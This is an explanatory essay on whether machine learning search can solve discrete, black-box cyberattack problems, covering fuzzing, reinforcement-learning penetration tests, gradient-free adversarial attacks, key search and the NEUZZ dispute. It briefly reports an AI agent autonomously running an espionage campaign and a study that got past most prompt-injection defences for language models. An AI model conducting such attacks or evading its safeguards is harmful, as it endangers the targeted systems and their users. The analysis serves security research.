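# Can machine learning search solve discrete, black-box cyberattack problems?

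## What makes an attack problem discrete and black-box?

Much of the work in a cyberattack is search. An attacker has to find a weakness in a computer system, then a series of actions that turns the weakness into access, and there are usually far too many possibilities to try them all. Programmers have automated parts of this search since about 1990, mostly with random trial and hand-written rules. Machine learning was applied to the problem later. In this family of methods, a program improves at some measurable objective by learning from data or from its own attempts. Machine learning did very well on images, text and games like Go, but it was much less clear whether it would do well at attack, because attack problems tend to give a learner little information to learn from.

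Suppose someone wants to find a file that crashes an image viewer, because crashes often point to a security flaw. A file is a string of bytes, each with 256 possible values, so there are more than 10^240 possible files of just 100 bytes. The searcher gives the program one file after another and watches how it responds. Almost none of the files cause a crash, and the program's response to a file one byte away from causing a crash can look the same as its response to a file many bytes away.

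An attack on a network is another example. An attacker controls one machine in an office and wants access to the server that holds the customer records. They don't know how many other machines there are, which ones they can reach, or what software each one runs, so they scan the network by sending probes and reading the replies. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) simulates a version of this problem. Firewalls divide the hosts (the machines on the network) into groups, and the attacker must gain full administrator rights on two hosts that hold something valuable. The simulator generates a new network for every attempt, with perhaps five hosts one time and eight the next, so memorising a route doesn't help.

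### Four separate properties

Attack problems can be hard because they are discrete, black-box, partially observed or adversarial, and these four properties are easy to confuse.

A problem is discrete when its candidates are separate choices, such as bytes or commands, with no continuous steps between them. An engineer designing a bridge can make a beam one millimetre thicker and calculate whether the bridge gets slightly stronger. Such a problem has a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input most improves a numerical score. The command "log in" has no slightly larger version, so a search over commands has no gradient to follow. Suppose an image program checks whether four bytes of a file equal one particular value. A file with three correct bytes fails the same way as a file with none, and a random guess passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. Because of odds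 like these, *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) rates random changes to an input as extremely unlikely to get past a specific condition.

A black-box target is a system that the searcher can only query, seeing its outputs but not its inner workings. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) surveys tools that test programs with generated inputs, and sorts them by what they observe during each run. A black-box tool observes only inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool analyses the program's internals. To run faster, a grey-box tool collects only partial information, typically coverage, meaning the parts of the program's code that a set of inputs has exercised. People who test whole networks use the same terms slightly differently, to describe how much the tester knows at the start. Simon and colleagues describe black-box testing as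 imitating an outsider with no prior knowledge, and grey-box testing as imitating an insider.

Partial observability means that the searcher sees only part of the target's state and must act to learn more. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Partial observability differs from the black-box property because a searcher can know how a target works without knowing its current state. A poker player knows every rule of the game but can't see the other hands. Likewise, an attacker may have read the source code of every program in an office without knowing which machine runs which. Conversely, the image program's code may be secret, but if the program starts afresh for each file, the searcher has no changing state to track.

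A problem is adversarial when a defender may respond. Zennaro and Erdődi (2020) isolated this effect with a toy case in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. A server has 16 ports (numbered entry points for network traffic), one of which leads to the prize. A scan reveals the right port, but with probability *p* the server detects the scan and moves the prize to a random port. When *p* is 0.1, scanning before attacking is still a good plan. When *p* is 1, the result of every scan is immediately out of date, and the learning program fell back on guessing. The scenario is rather unrealistic, as Zennaro and Erdődi acknowledge, but it shows that a defender can thwart a search without fixing the flaw.

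Real targets have these properties to different degrees. If the image program is open source, the attacker can read the code and run a private copy that records coverage, so the target is hardly a black box, although its inputs are still discrete. A simulator can also make a target less of a black box. NASim, the network simulator that Simon and colleagues extended, gives the attacking program the address of every host even in its "partially observable" mode, whereas on a real network the attacker may have to find the hosts. According to *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, a page in NASim's documentation, the simulator does this because a fixed list of possible actions suits neural networks with a fixed number of outputs.

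Error messages also matter. After each action, the simulator of Simon and colleagues reports success, a connection error, a permission error or an undefined error. A permission error suggests that the attacker has reached the machine and lacks only the access rights. A signal that a failed attempt came closer to success is intermediate feedback. Zennaro and Erdődi describe the opposite extreme, a "max-entropy system", which has a flaw but answers every attempt with only "success" or "failure", so no attempt gives any information about the others. A good combination lock works this way. Against such a system, no learning method or human can do better than trying every possibility.

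### Flaws, tests and test sites

The US standards agency NIST defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. An *exploit* is the code or series of actions that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a crash is not the same as having an exploit, because someone still has to work out whether the crash gives an attacker any control.

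A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack that looks for weaknesses. A capture-the-flag task is a small, self-contained version of one. The organisers plant a vulnerability in a system and hide a "flag" behind it, and whoever retrieves the flag solves the task. The flag is a verifier, a quick and reliable test of whether an attempt succeeded. The target usually stays the same throughout, but in some competitions a defending team patches its services while the attackers work.

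A cyber range is an isolated network for practising or measuring attack and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes these as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, tools and applications, often with a simulated internet attached. Researchers who test AI on attack and defence tasks sometimes report a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate. Uplift is the extra attack capability a person or group gains from AI over the tools they already had. A model could have a long time horizon but give little uplift to someone whose existing tools do the same job.

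### How each method chooses its next attempt

Most modern neural networks are trained using gradients. The training program measures how wrong the network's output is, calculates which way to nudge each of the network's many adjustable numbers to reduce the error, nudges them all, and repeats. This works because the numbers are continuous and the training program has access to every step of the calculation. An attacker can't apply the same procedure directly to the bytes of a file when the only feedback is whether a program crashes. They can, however, use gradients to train a separate network that proposes the files, which is one reason to be careful with the claim that attack problems "have no gradient".

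Fuzzing is running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. The fuzzer either builds inputs from scratch or randomly changes valid examples. A component that Manès and colleagues call a bug oracle then checks whether each run violated a security rule, for example by crashing. The simplest black-box fuzzers don't use the results of earlier inputs to choose the next one, but they make up for this by testing inputs quickly.

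Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates, discards the poor ones, and randomly changes the good ones to produce the next generation. It doesn't need a gradient, but it needs a score that ranks some failed candidates above others. Code coverage can provide this score, because an input that reaches new code is worth keeping even if it doesn't crash the program. Many modern grey-box fuzzers work this way, so fuzzing and evolutionary search overlap a good deal.

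In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer sets the reward. Zennaro and Erdődi, for example, normally deducted one point per attempt and gave 100 points for capturing the flag. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimated reward in the current situation, based on past experience, but sometimes tries another in case it turns out better. These estimates improve over many rounds. If reward comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions, the program may try actions for a long time before it receives any reward to learn from.

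A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop. The model writes a command, and other software runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing the next one. The model was trained on an enormous body of text, including source code and writing about computer security, and its internal numbers normally stay fixed during an attempt. Its choice of what to try next therefore depends on that training and what has happened so far. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in an attempt, and therefore how long it can continue.

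### The sceptical argument

One can now state the case against learned search fairly precisely:

1. Machine learning's successes relied on gradients, or on millions of cheap trials with informative feedback.
2. Attack problems offer neither.
3. So attack problems will not yield to learned search.

Not many people have defended all three lines in this bald form. But several assessments from before 2022 come close to parts of it.

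At a US National Academies workshop, recorded in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), a participant asked what machine learning could do for an attacker who wanted to take down Google worldwide and knew little about its network. The computer scientist John Manferdelli answered that the attacker might pick up data that the target discloses by accident. With no data and no upfront information at all, he said, the problem would not be amenable to machine learning and would become "a general AI question, or worse". Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, another participant, observed that most successes had come from systems built for one narrow, well-defined problem.

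Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) gave the fullest cautious view of machine learning for attack in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They judged machine learning "overhyped and yet still important", and their doubts were not only about gradients. They argued that a learning system needs a single measurable objective, while real operations involve trade-offs, such as between speed and stealth. It also needs data, and an attacker who can make only a few guesses at a few passwords never collects enough results to learn from. To get data about a particular network, the attacker may first have to break into it, and by then may no longer need machine learning. Ordinary automation also already worked well. The NotPetya worm of 2017 did billions of dollars of damage with a common tool for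 stealing credentials and a known vulnerability.

This argument supports the second premise, and it was fairly good for its time. But Buchanan and colleagues didn't draw the sceptic's conclusion from it. They expected machine learning to help find vulnerabilities, and they thought RL might someday be a game changer. Learning systems had mastered Go and the video game StarCraft II years earlier than experts expected, so they called it imprudent to rule out a usable RL system for attackers within a few years.

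CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021) started from existing research on the trouble machine learning has in changing environments with adaptive adversaries. In *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, another CSET study, Musser and Garriott (2021) wrote mainly about defence, but pointed out that even Go and StarCraft are more structured and easier to model than cybersecurity. They noted that RL experiments on penetration testing typically used simulated networks of around ten machines, and that the computation needed grew quickly with network size. They also noted that Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest for autonomous hacking systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found its vulnerabilities without any machine learning.

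Zennaro and Erdődi came closest to the argument's premises when they wrote that games have fixed rules a learner can discover, whereas a well-defended system leaks as little information as possible and may change under attack. Even in a very easy puzzle with 64 ports, a static target and a two-step solution (scan, then attack), their program needed almost 200 rounds to learn the best strategy, far more than a human would. They concluded that learners would probably need some prior knowledge, such as examples of successful attacks to imitate.

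Carrier Management (2018) reported on a study in which 25 researchers warned that malicious users would soon exploit AI for automated hacking, among other things. The study focused on developments plausible within five years.

Buchanan and colleagues discussed the language models of 2020 mostly as writers of deceptive emails, not as agents that issue commands. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out operations autonomously. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. The case is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's conclusion, but it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

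The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because something else, such as prior knowledge, might replace gradients and informative trials that are easy to run. It is also unclear what counts as *learned* search. The popular fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop uses an evolutionary method, but Buchanan and colleagues note that people don't usually call it machine learning. Its success would show that search can work without a gradient, but not whether learning adds anything.

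Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. The theory of search and the record of evolutionary fuzzers show how much feedback a search needs, which bears on the first premise. Comparisons of fuzzers with and without machine learning test the second premise in software, where an attacker with a copy of the program can easily run it millions of times. RL experiments on simulated networks test whether a simulator can supply the easy trials that a real network doesn't, though Simon and colleagues mention that resetting even a virtual network for each attempt is uncomfortably slow. Tests of language-model agents, on software and on cyber ranges, bear on the inference itself, since these agents bring knowledge from elsewhere. Experiments that vary the token budget or the hints an agent receives can help separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of search. Trials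 against active defenders and live systems test the adversarial part of the second premise, because there a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and what the attacker learned from it may no longer be true.

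## How can a search make progress without a gradient?

A searcher with no gradient can always try candidates one by one, and the cost of doing so is easy to calculate. Suppose there are *N* candidates, *M* of them are solutions, and each try gives only "success" or "failure". If the searcher works in random order and never repeats a candidate, the average number of tries up to and including the first success is

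(*N* + 1) / (*M* + 1).

When the candidates are lined up in the order the searcher will try them, the *M* solutions split the *N* − *M* failures into *M* + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first solution and the one after the last. Because the order is random, every stretch has the same average length, (*N* − *M*)/(*M* + 1). The searcher works through the first stretch and then needs one more try to reach a solution, so the average number of tries is (*N* + 1)/(*M* + 1). With nine candidates, the average is five tries if there is one solution and two if there are four.

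If *M* of *N* candidates are solutions, a random search that doesn't record what it has tried needs *N*/*M* tries on average. When there is only one solution, keeping a perfect record only roughly halves that number. The order of the tries makes no difference if the solutions are equally likely to be anywhere.

### The four-byte check

For the image program's check of four bytes, with one right value among about 4.3 billion, the formula gives about 2.1 billion tries.

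Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, and the searcher can see how far the check got. The searcher finds the first byte in 128.5 tries on average and 256 at most, then holds it fixed and works on the second. All four bytes take about 514 tries on average and 1,024 at most. The program accepts the same files as before, but the search takes about four million times fewer tries on average.

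A program that gave even more feedback might report whether each try was too high or too low. Each try would then halve the remaining range, so about 32 tries would be enough.

| What the searcher sees | Four-byte value | Eight-byte value |
|---|---|---|
| Only success or failure (average) | 2.1 billion tries | 9.2 × 10^18 tries |
| How many leading bytes are right (average) | 514 tries | 1,028 tries |
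| Whether the guess is too high or too low | about 32 tries | about 64 tries |

Speed can make up for missing feedback when the problem is small. A computer that tests a thousand files a second would find the four-byte value in about 25 days, which a tester might accept. At the same speed, the eight-byte value would take about 290 million years without feedback, but about one second with byte-by-byte feedback. If a program's response time grew with the number of correct bytes, an attacker could use the timing to guess a secret value one byte at a time. Programmers who handle secret values therefore write comparisons that take equally long whichever byte is wrong.

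A searcher with a wrong byte doesn't learn which way to change it or by how much, so the byte-by-byte signal is not a gradient. But even quite crude feedback can make a search practical, as long as some failures look different from others. The sceptic's first premise is therefore too narrow if it is only about gradients.

### No free lunch

One might hope for a search method so good that it needs no such help. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that there isn't one, at least on average over all possible problems. Take a finite set of candidates, a finite set of scores, and every function that assigns a score to each candidate. Let *a* and *b* be any two search methods that never repeat a candidate, and let *d* be any sequence of *m* scores. Then

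Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over all the functions *f*. In words, if every function is equally likely, the two methods have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. It follows that they also have the same average for the best score found, the number of tries to the first success, or anything else that depends only on the scores.

Averaged over all possible scoring functions, a method that moves towards high scores does no better than one that moves away from them. With three candidates, A, B and C, and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. If a search tries A and gets a 1, four functions remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so the result for A gives no reason to try B before C. The same is true in larger cases.

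The theorem implies that no attack program can beat every rival on every conceivable target, but it doesn't rule out methods that beat random search on the targets that exist. This is because its average gives equal weight to all functions, and nearly all of them are patternless lists of scores. Writing down a typical yes-or-no function of a four-byte value would take 4.3 billion separate answers, or about half a gigabyte, while the check in the image program fits on one line.

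Real programs are a tiny and very unusual subset of all possible functions. Similar inputs often follow the same path through the code, files of one type begin in similar ways, and programmers repeat each other's mistakes. A method that fits these regularities can beat random search on every program that anyone is likely to test, although it does worse on functions that nobody will ever write.

Still, a short description doesn't make a function easy to search. The all-at-once check is about as simple as a program gets, yet a searcher who can't see inside it needs 2.1 billion tries. To make progress, the searcher needs a target with some regularity and a way to use it. Whether attack problems meet both conditions is an empirical question, so the theorem can't settle the dispute.

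### From a flag to a distance

Search-based software testing faces the same difficulty. It uses an evolutionary or similar search to find inputs that make a program execute a chosen piece of code. *Automated Software Test Data Generation* (Korel, 1990) describes how to give such a search a useful score. Suppose the chosen code runs only if two numbers, *x* and *y*, are equal. The score is the distance |*x* − *y*|. Every input may fail the condition, but an input with a distance of 20 is closer to meeting it than one with a distance of 900, so the search can keep changes that reduce the distance.

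Now suppose the programmer compares *x* and *y* a few lines earlier and stores the result, true or false, in a variable. Testers call such a variable a flag (unrelated to the flags in capture-the-flag tasks). If the later condition checks only the flag, the program behaves exactly as before, but the search can no longer measure how far *x* is from *y*. Every failing input gets the same score, so a graph of the scores would be a plateau with one narrow hole in it. On the plateau, an evolutionary search does no better than random search and has extra bookkeeping to do.

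*Testability Transformation* (Harman, Hu and colleagues, 2004) proposed rewriting the program for the search. In simple cases, the rewritten version replaces the flag with the original comparison, which restores the distance. The tester uses this version to find inputs and then discards it. It doesn't have to compute the same results as the original, as long as the inputs it yields still exercise the intended code. Flags set in a loop are harder to handle. If a program goes through a list and clears the flag at the first bad item, a helpful score would have to count the bad items, which the original code never does.

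This remedy requires access to the program. An attacker can't rewrite the code on a remote server, but they can sometimes rewrite their own copy of the same software.

The distance must also be related to how close the searcher is to a solution. It isn't if the program passes *x* through a cryptographic hash function before comparing it. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string, and changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. The searcher can still calculate the difference between two hashes, but a small difference is an accident and doesn't make the next candidate more likely to succeed. Milder versions of this problem are common, because a distance can also lead a search into a dead end where every small change increases the distance.

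Code coverage measures progress more coarsely than a distance does. Neural smoothing trains a network to approximate the program's abrupt behaviour with a continuous function.

### Four sources of leverage

Intermediate feedback is thus one way to avoid the many trials that blind search needs. A searcher may also have prior knowledge, a learned approximation of the target, or a verifier that takes little compute to run, and these work quite differently.

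Prior knowledge lets a searcher try the likeliest candidates first. Suppose a password could be any of a million strings, but there is a 50% chance that it is one of 100 popular ones. Trying the popular ones first takes about 250,000 tries on average, instead of the 500,000 needed without that knowledge. The gain is much larger for an attacker with many similar targets, who can give up on each one after 100 tries and so needs only about 150 tries per success. Attackers often don't care which target they get into, so an average over a single target can badly understate how much prior knowledge helps them.

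A searcher can save queries by training a model to predict the target's responses from its responses to past inputs. The searcher then searches the model and tries only the most promising candidates on the real target. If the model is a neural network, the searcher can also follow its gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a substitute for a company's online digit classifier on its outputs for several thousand queries, then altered images to make the substitute misclassify them. The real classifier misclassified 84% of those images.

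The method fails when the responses are all alike. A model trained on failed guesses at the four-byte value would learn to predict "failure" every time. Its predictions would be more than 99.9999999% accurate but would not help the search choose its next guess.

A verifier doesn't improve the candidates at all, but it makes bad ones cheap. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, then 100 attempts include at least one success about 63% of the time, and 459 attempts include one 99% of the time. With a verifier, the searcher can pick out the success. Without one, they have a pile of 459 candidates and no idea which to use. (Running a language model many times on one task relies on the same arithmetic, except that its attempts are rarely independent.)

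The verifier has to be reliable as well as quick to run. Suppose one candidate in a million is a real solution, and a test wrongly passes one bad candidate in a thousand. Every real solution will then come with about a thousand false alarms that somebody has to sort through. Attackers are fairly lucky here, because it is clear whether a program crashed or a login worked.

### Guessing a key and studying a cipher

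A random 128-bit key is the extreme case, where the searcher has only a verifier. An encryption key is a secret number that a cipher uses to scramble a message. If a sound random generator chose the key, all 2^128 possibilities (about 3.4 × 10^38) are equally likely, so prior knowledge doesn't help. With a good cipher, a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same sort of gibberish as any other wrong key, so a model trained on failed guesses has nothing to learn.

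The verifier works perfectly, since the right key turns the message into readable text. But at a trillion guesses a second, the search would take about 5 × 10^18 years on average, nearly 400 million times the age of the universe. As with a good combination lock, no AI system can shorten the search by guessing better.

This limit applies to guessing keys, but not to breaking ciphers in general. The design of a modern cipher is usually public, so a mathematician can look in it for structure, meaning a regularity that gives the key or a forged message without a search through all the keys. This is a search among ideas, and it can use the other kinds of leverage. The researcher can draw on decades of published work, test an idea on a small version of the cipher, and time it to see whether a change made it faster.

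RSA, which is widely used for encryption and digital signatures, shows how large the difference can be. A 1024-bit RSA key, now obsolete, is the product of two secret primes of about 512 bits each, and there are more than 10^151 primes of that size, far too many to try in turn. But multiplication has a great deal of structure that the best factoring methods exploit, and their running time grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the key, as *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026) explains. Those methods are still too slow for the 2048-bit keys in common use.

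The usual estimate for factoring a 1024-bit key is 500,000 to 1 million core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). At a few billion operations a second, that is at most about 10^23 operations. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria then forged a signature in 1,380 core-years without factoring, according to McKay (2026) in *New Technique Bypasses 1,024-Bit RSA Without Factoring It*.

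*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two AI agents at Google DeepMind repeated the forgery in 391 core-years. It also reports that a separate DeepMind paper proposed a way to factor each further 1024-bit key with about 30 times less computation, once a large preparatory computation is complete. Most of the saving on the forgery came from faster code and better organisation of the calculation. The thirtyfold figure comes from a mathematical model of an algorithm that nobody has yet implemented. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

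Speeding up code is a search with excellent feedback. Antipov counts 336 distributed experiments by the agents, which could time each one and try to beat that time with the next version. So the forgery result is weaker evidence that the agents can find new structure than the headlines might suggest.

A result from Anthropic is better evidence. One of its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, developed an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of a NIST contest for new standards. Halving an effective key size of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

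On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released theoretical papers, with results found by unreleased Claude models, on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids of points with very many dimensions. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main result is a quantum algorithm that is dramatically slower than existing methods at the key sizes in use and would beat them only on much larger keys. Anthropic said that the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. One would expect this pattern, because the regularity that lets designers use smaller keys in structured lattices is also what a search for weaknesses needs.

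Two days later, the US NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but judged that these posed no immediate and widespread threat to it. Experts also told a trade publication that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The arithmetic of the 128-bit key still holds, but no one can use it to predict how long a particular cipher will last.

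### Switching the gradient off

Researchers can measure how much a search loses without a gradient by attacking image classifiers. They can give an attacking program the whole neural network, including its gradients, or only the network's answers, and keep everything else the same. Most attack problems don't allow this comparison because they never had a gradient to remove.

The attacker tries to make the network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. With the gradient, the attacking program can calculate how to adjust every pixel at once. Against a network with no special defences, it nearly always succeeds within tens or hundreds of steps.

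Without access to the gradient, the program could estimate it by nudging one number at a time and watching the network's scores. But a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so a single estimate would take more than a quarter of a million queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used fewer queries by nudging all the pixels together in random patterns and averaging the effects. They tested their program on Inception v3, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, and each attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

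Removing the gradient, and then most of the remaining feedback, greatly increased the number of queries the attack needed but only slightly reduced its success rate. When the program received the network's scores, it succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When it received only the top label's score, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. When it received the top label without a score, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of about 2.7 million queries.

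Even the last version had some guidance. The program started from an image that already had the desired label and moved gradually towards the original, checking that the label stayed the same. It could also add random noise to an image and count how often the label stayed the same, which turned a yes-or-no answer into a rough score. An attacker guessing the four-byte value has no successful input to start from.

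*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradient estimates. It changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the score improves. On Inception v3 it succeeded on 99.7% of images, with an average of about 200 queries. That number isn't directly comparable with the 11,550, because the task was easier: any wrong label counted as a success. Against some defended networks, the random search beat attacks that used the gradient.

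The gradient gives a search extra information, but some defences make it less useful without making the network more robust, just as a flag can hide a search's distance from its goal without changing the program. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this effect in seven of nine defences from a single conference. They got past six completely and the seventh partially.

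These results are encouraging for gradient-free search, but image classifiers are unusually easy targets. Nearly every image has wrongly classified neighbours, so *M* in the formula is huge, whereas a program may have only a few exploitable flaws. Pixel values are also close to continuous, so the experiments test search against a black-box target but not over discrete inputs. Finally, researchers can query a classifier many times with little effort, while a login page may lock an attacker out after five wrong guesses.

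Text is discrete, so it is closer to the problems that attackers face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences meant to stop hostile prompts from making language models break their rules. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. They found gradient methods less dependable than methods that work on the text directly.

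## Has machine learning made fuzzing more effective?

Ordinary fuzzers found a great many bugs without any neural network, so a learned fuzzer has to beat an ordinary one to show that the learning helps. The usual baseline is coverage-guided fuzzing, which Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2023), in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, describe as the most common type. A tester starts the fuzzer with a few valid files, such as small images for an image viewer. The fuzzer then repeats four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

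1. Choose one of the saved files.
2. Make some random changes to a copy, such as flipping a bit or deleting a block of bytes.
3. Run the program on the copy and record which edges it follows. (An edge is a jump from one block of code to another.)
4. Save the copy if it reached an edge that no earlier file had reached. Otherwise discard it. Report any crash.

This is evolutionary search, with the saved files as the population and new coverage as the score. An edge counts as new only once, so the fuzzer may discard a file that it would have saved an hour earlier.

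A fuzzer needs far fewer tries if it can save partial successes. Suppose a file has to pass three checks before it reaches the buggy code, and a random change gets past any one of them once in 1,000 tries. Passing all three at once would take about a billion tries. If passing each check leads to new code, the fuzzer can save the file after every success and needs only about 3,000 tries, provided it keeps picking the right file and later changes don't undo the earlier ones.

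Coverage doesn't help with the four-byte check, because every wrong value follows the same edges. A tool called laf-intel remedies this without machine learning. It compiles the program to compare one byte at a time, so each correct byte leads to a new edge. Like the rewritten programs that deal with the flag problem, this gives the search a signal that the original program lacked.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made this kind of fuzzing popular, and AFL++ is its successor. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025), a study of mutations guided by language models, first compared three ordinary fuzzers to find a strong baseline. In one-hour runs, AFL++ had the highest branch coverage on 18 benchmarks and AFL on 12, counting ties. A new method that beats AFL may therefore still lose to AFL++, the fuzzer a competent tester would use.

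### A smooth copy of the program

*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called neural program smoothing. The program itself has no gradient, so the fuzzer trains a neural network to imitate the program and follows the network's gradient.

NEUZZ first runs AFL for an hour, which yields about 2,000 files on average, along with the edges that each one reaches. It uses this data to train a small network that takes a file's bytes and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, predicting whether the file will reach it. NEUZZ then takes a file, picks an edge that the file doesn't reach, and calculates the gradient, which measures how much each byte affects the prediction for that edge. It changes the bytes with the largest gradients, first in the direction given by the gradient's sign. After about a million mutated files, NEUZZ retrains the network, adding the files that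 reached new code.

The paper illustrates the idea with a program that computes 3^(*a* + *b*) and has a bug on the branch for results between 1 and 2. An input reaches the bug only if *a* + *b* is between 0 and about 0.63. Suppose AFL has found inputs on both sides of this narrow range but none inside it. The output of a network trained on those inputs will slope from one side to the other, and the slope gives the fuzzer a direction to search in.

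In the reported 24-hour runs on ten real programs, NEUZZ found 60 bugs and AFL found 29. NEUZZ also reached about three times as many new edges as the rival fuzzers, not counting those from the first hour.

She and colleagues also tested NEUZZ on LAVA-M, a set of programs with planted bugs, each behind a check of a four-byte value. NEUZZ found all 44 bugs in one program and all 57 in another. But for this test they had instrumented the checks so that the fuzzer could see the result for each byte separately. The network's gradient helped by showing where in the file the important bytes were, but the search for their values was short because the separate results let the fuzzer find them one at a time, as in the byte-by-byte search of the previous section.

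### Two disputes about NEUZZ

*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) tested NEUZZ and a later variant, PreFuzz, against ordinary fuzzers on 23 programs. Each fuzzer ran 30 times on each program, for 24 hours each time, and the main experiment took over 11 CPU-years and 5.5 GPU-years. AFL reached more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs and more than PreFuzz on 18. AFL++ did best overall, with the highest coverage on ten programs. It also crashed all 12 programs that any fuzzer crashed, while NEUZZ crashed four.

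They also found that the network had learned very little. For one program, its predictions were almost the same for every file. For another, libpcap, it was right about 92% of the time, but only because a typical file reaches about 6% of the edges in the data, so "not reached" is nearly always the right answer. When it predicted that a file would reach an edge, it was right only about 6% of the time. Similarly, the model in the previous section learns to predict "failure" for every guess at a four-byte value.

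Nicolae and colleagues also found a more basic problem. The training data contain only edges that at least one file has already reached, so the network has no output for an undiscovered edge, and the fuzzer can't target one. It can target an edge that another file reached and find new code nearby by luck. The original NEUZZ paper confirms that NEUZZ dropped edges that no training file had reached.

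The inventors of NEUZZ answered angrily. She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal*, listed four errors in the re-evaluation:

- A bug in the setup left NEUZZ in a slow mode that starts the program afresh for each file, while its rivals ran in a fast mode.
- A programming mistake crashed NEUZZ's neural-network component, which ended its runs early.
- The training files came from several different starting files. NEUZZ needs training files that are all slight variations on one.
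- The final count left out one of the two folders in which NEUZZ saves its results.

They corrected these errors and ran NEUZZ and AFL five times each on four programs. NEUZZ reached more edges on all four, by 34% on the font library freetype, 27% on libxml, 10% on bloaty and 2% on curl. The two fuzzers ran at about the same speed.

Whether NEUZZ beats AFL is a separate question from whether it beats the best modern fuzzers. On AFL, the reply is more convincing. The errors it alleges are specific, it prints the faulty lines of code, and each error would have made NEUZZ perform worse. But the corrected test covers only four programs and was run by NEUZZ's inventors, so it is fairly weak evidence for a general advantage.

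The reply didn't test AFL++. The best evidence on AFL++ comes from Neuzz++, a version of the method that Nicolae and colleagues built into AFL++. Adding the network generally made AFL++ worse. With all runs combined, plain AFL++ reached more edges than Neuzz++ on 17 of the 23 programs, the same number on two and fewer on four. The setup bug, the crash and the missing folder concern the code for the original NEUZZ, so they don't explain this result. The complaint about mixed training files might explain part of it. Even so, nothing in the exchange shows that neural smoothing improves on a good modern fuzzer, and requiring one kind of starting file removes some of the convenience of fuzzing.

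### What makes a comparison fair

NEUZZ is not an unusual case. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce results from eight, most of which had nothing to do with machine learning. They couldn't fully support the claims they checked. Small differences in setup can easily be larger than the improvement that a paper reports:

| Problem in the comparison | Measured effect | Source |
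|---|---|---|
| All fuzzers run in the slow mode | AFL++ lost 56% to 84% of its coverage on four programs; AFL lost at most 35% | Nicolae and colleagues |
| Fuzzers start from different files | One set of files reached 814 edges before any fuzzing, the other 218 | Schloegel and colleagues |
| Coverage includes code that only the new fuzzer could see | An apparent lead of 8.4% over AFL++ fell to 1.7% on a neutral build | Schloegel and colleagues |

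The slow mode matters especially for machine learning because ordinary fuzzers rely on speed. Slowing every fuzzer down in an experiment removes most of that advantage and makes careful choices look better than they are.

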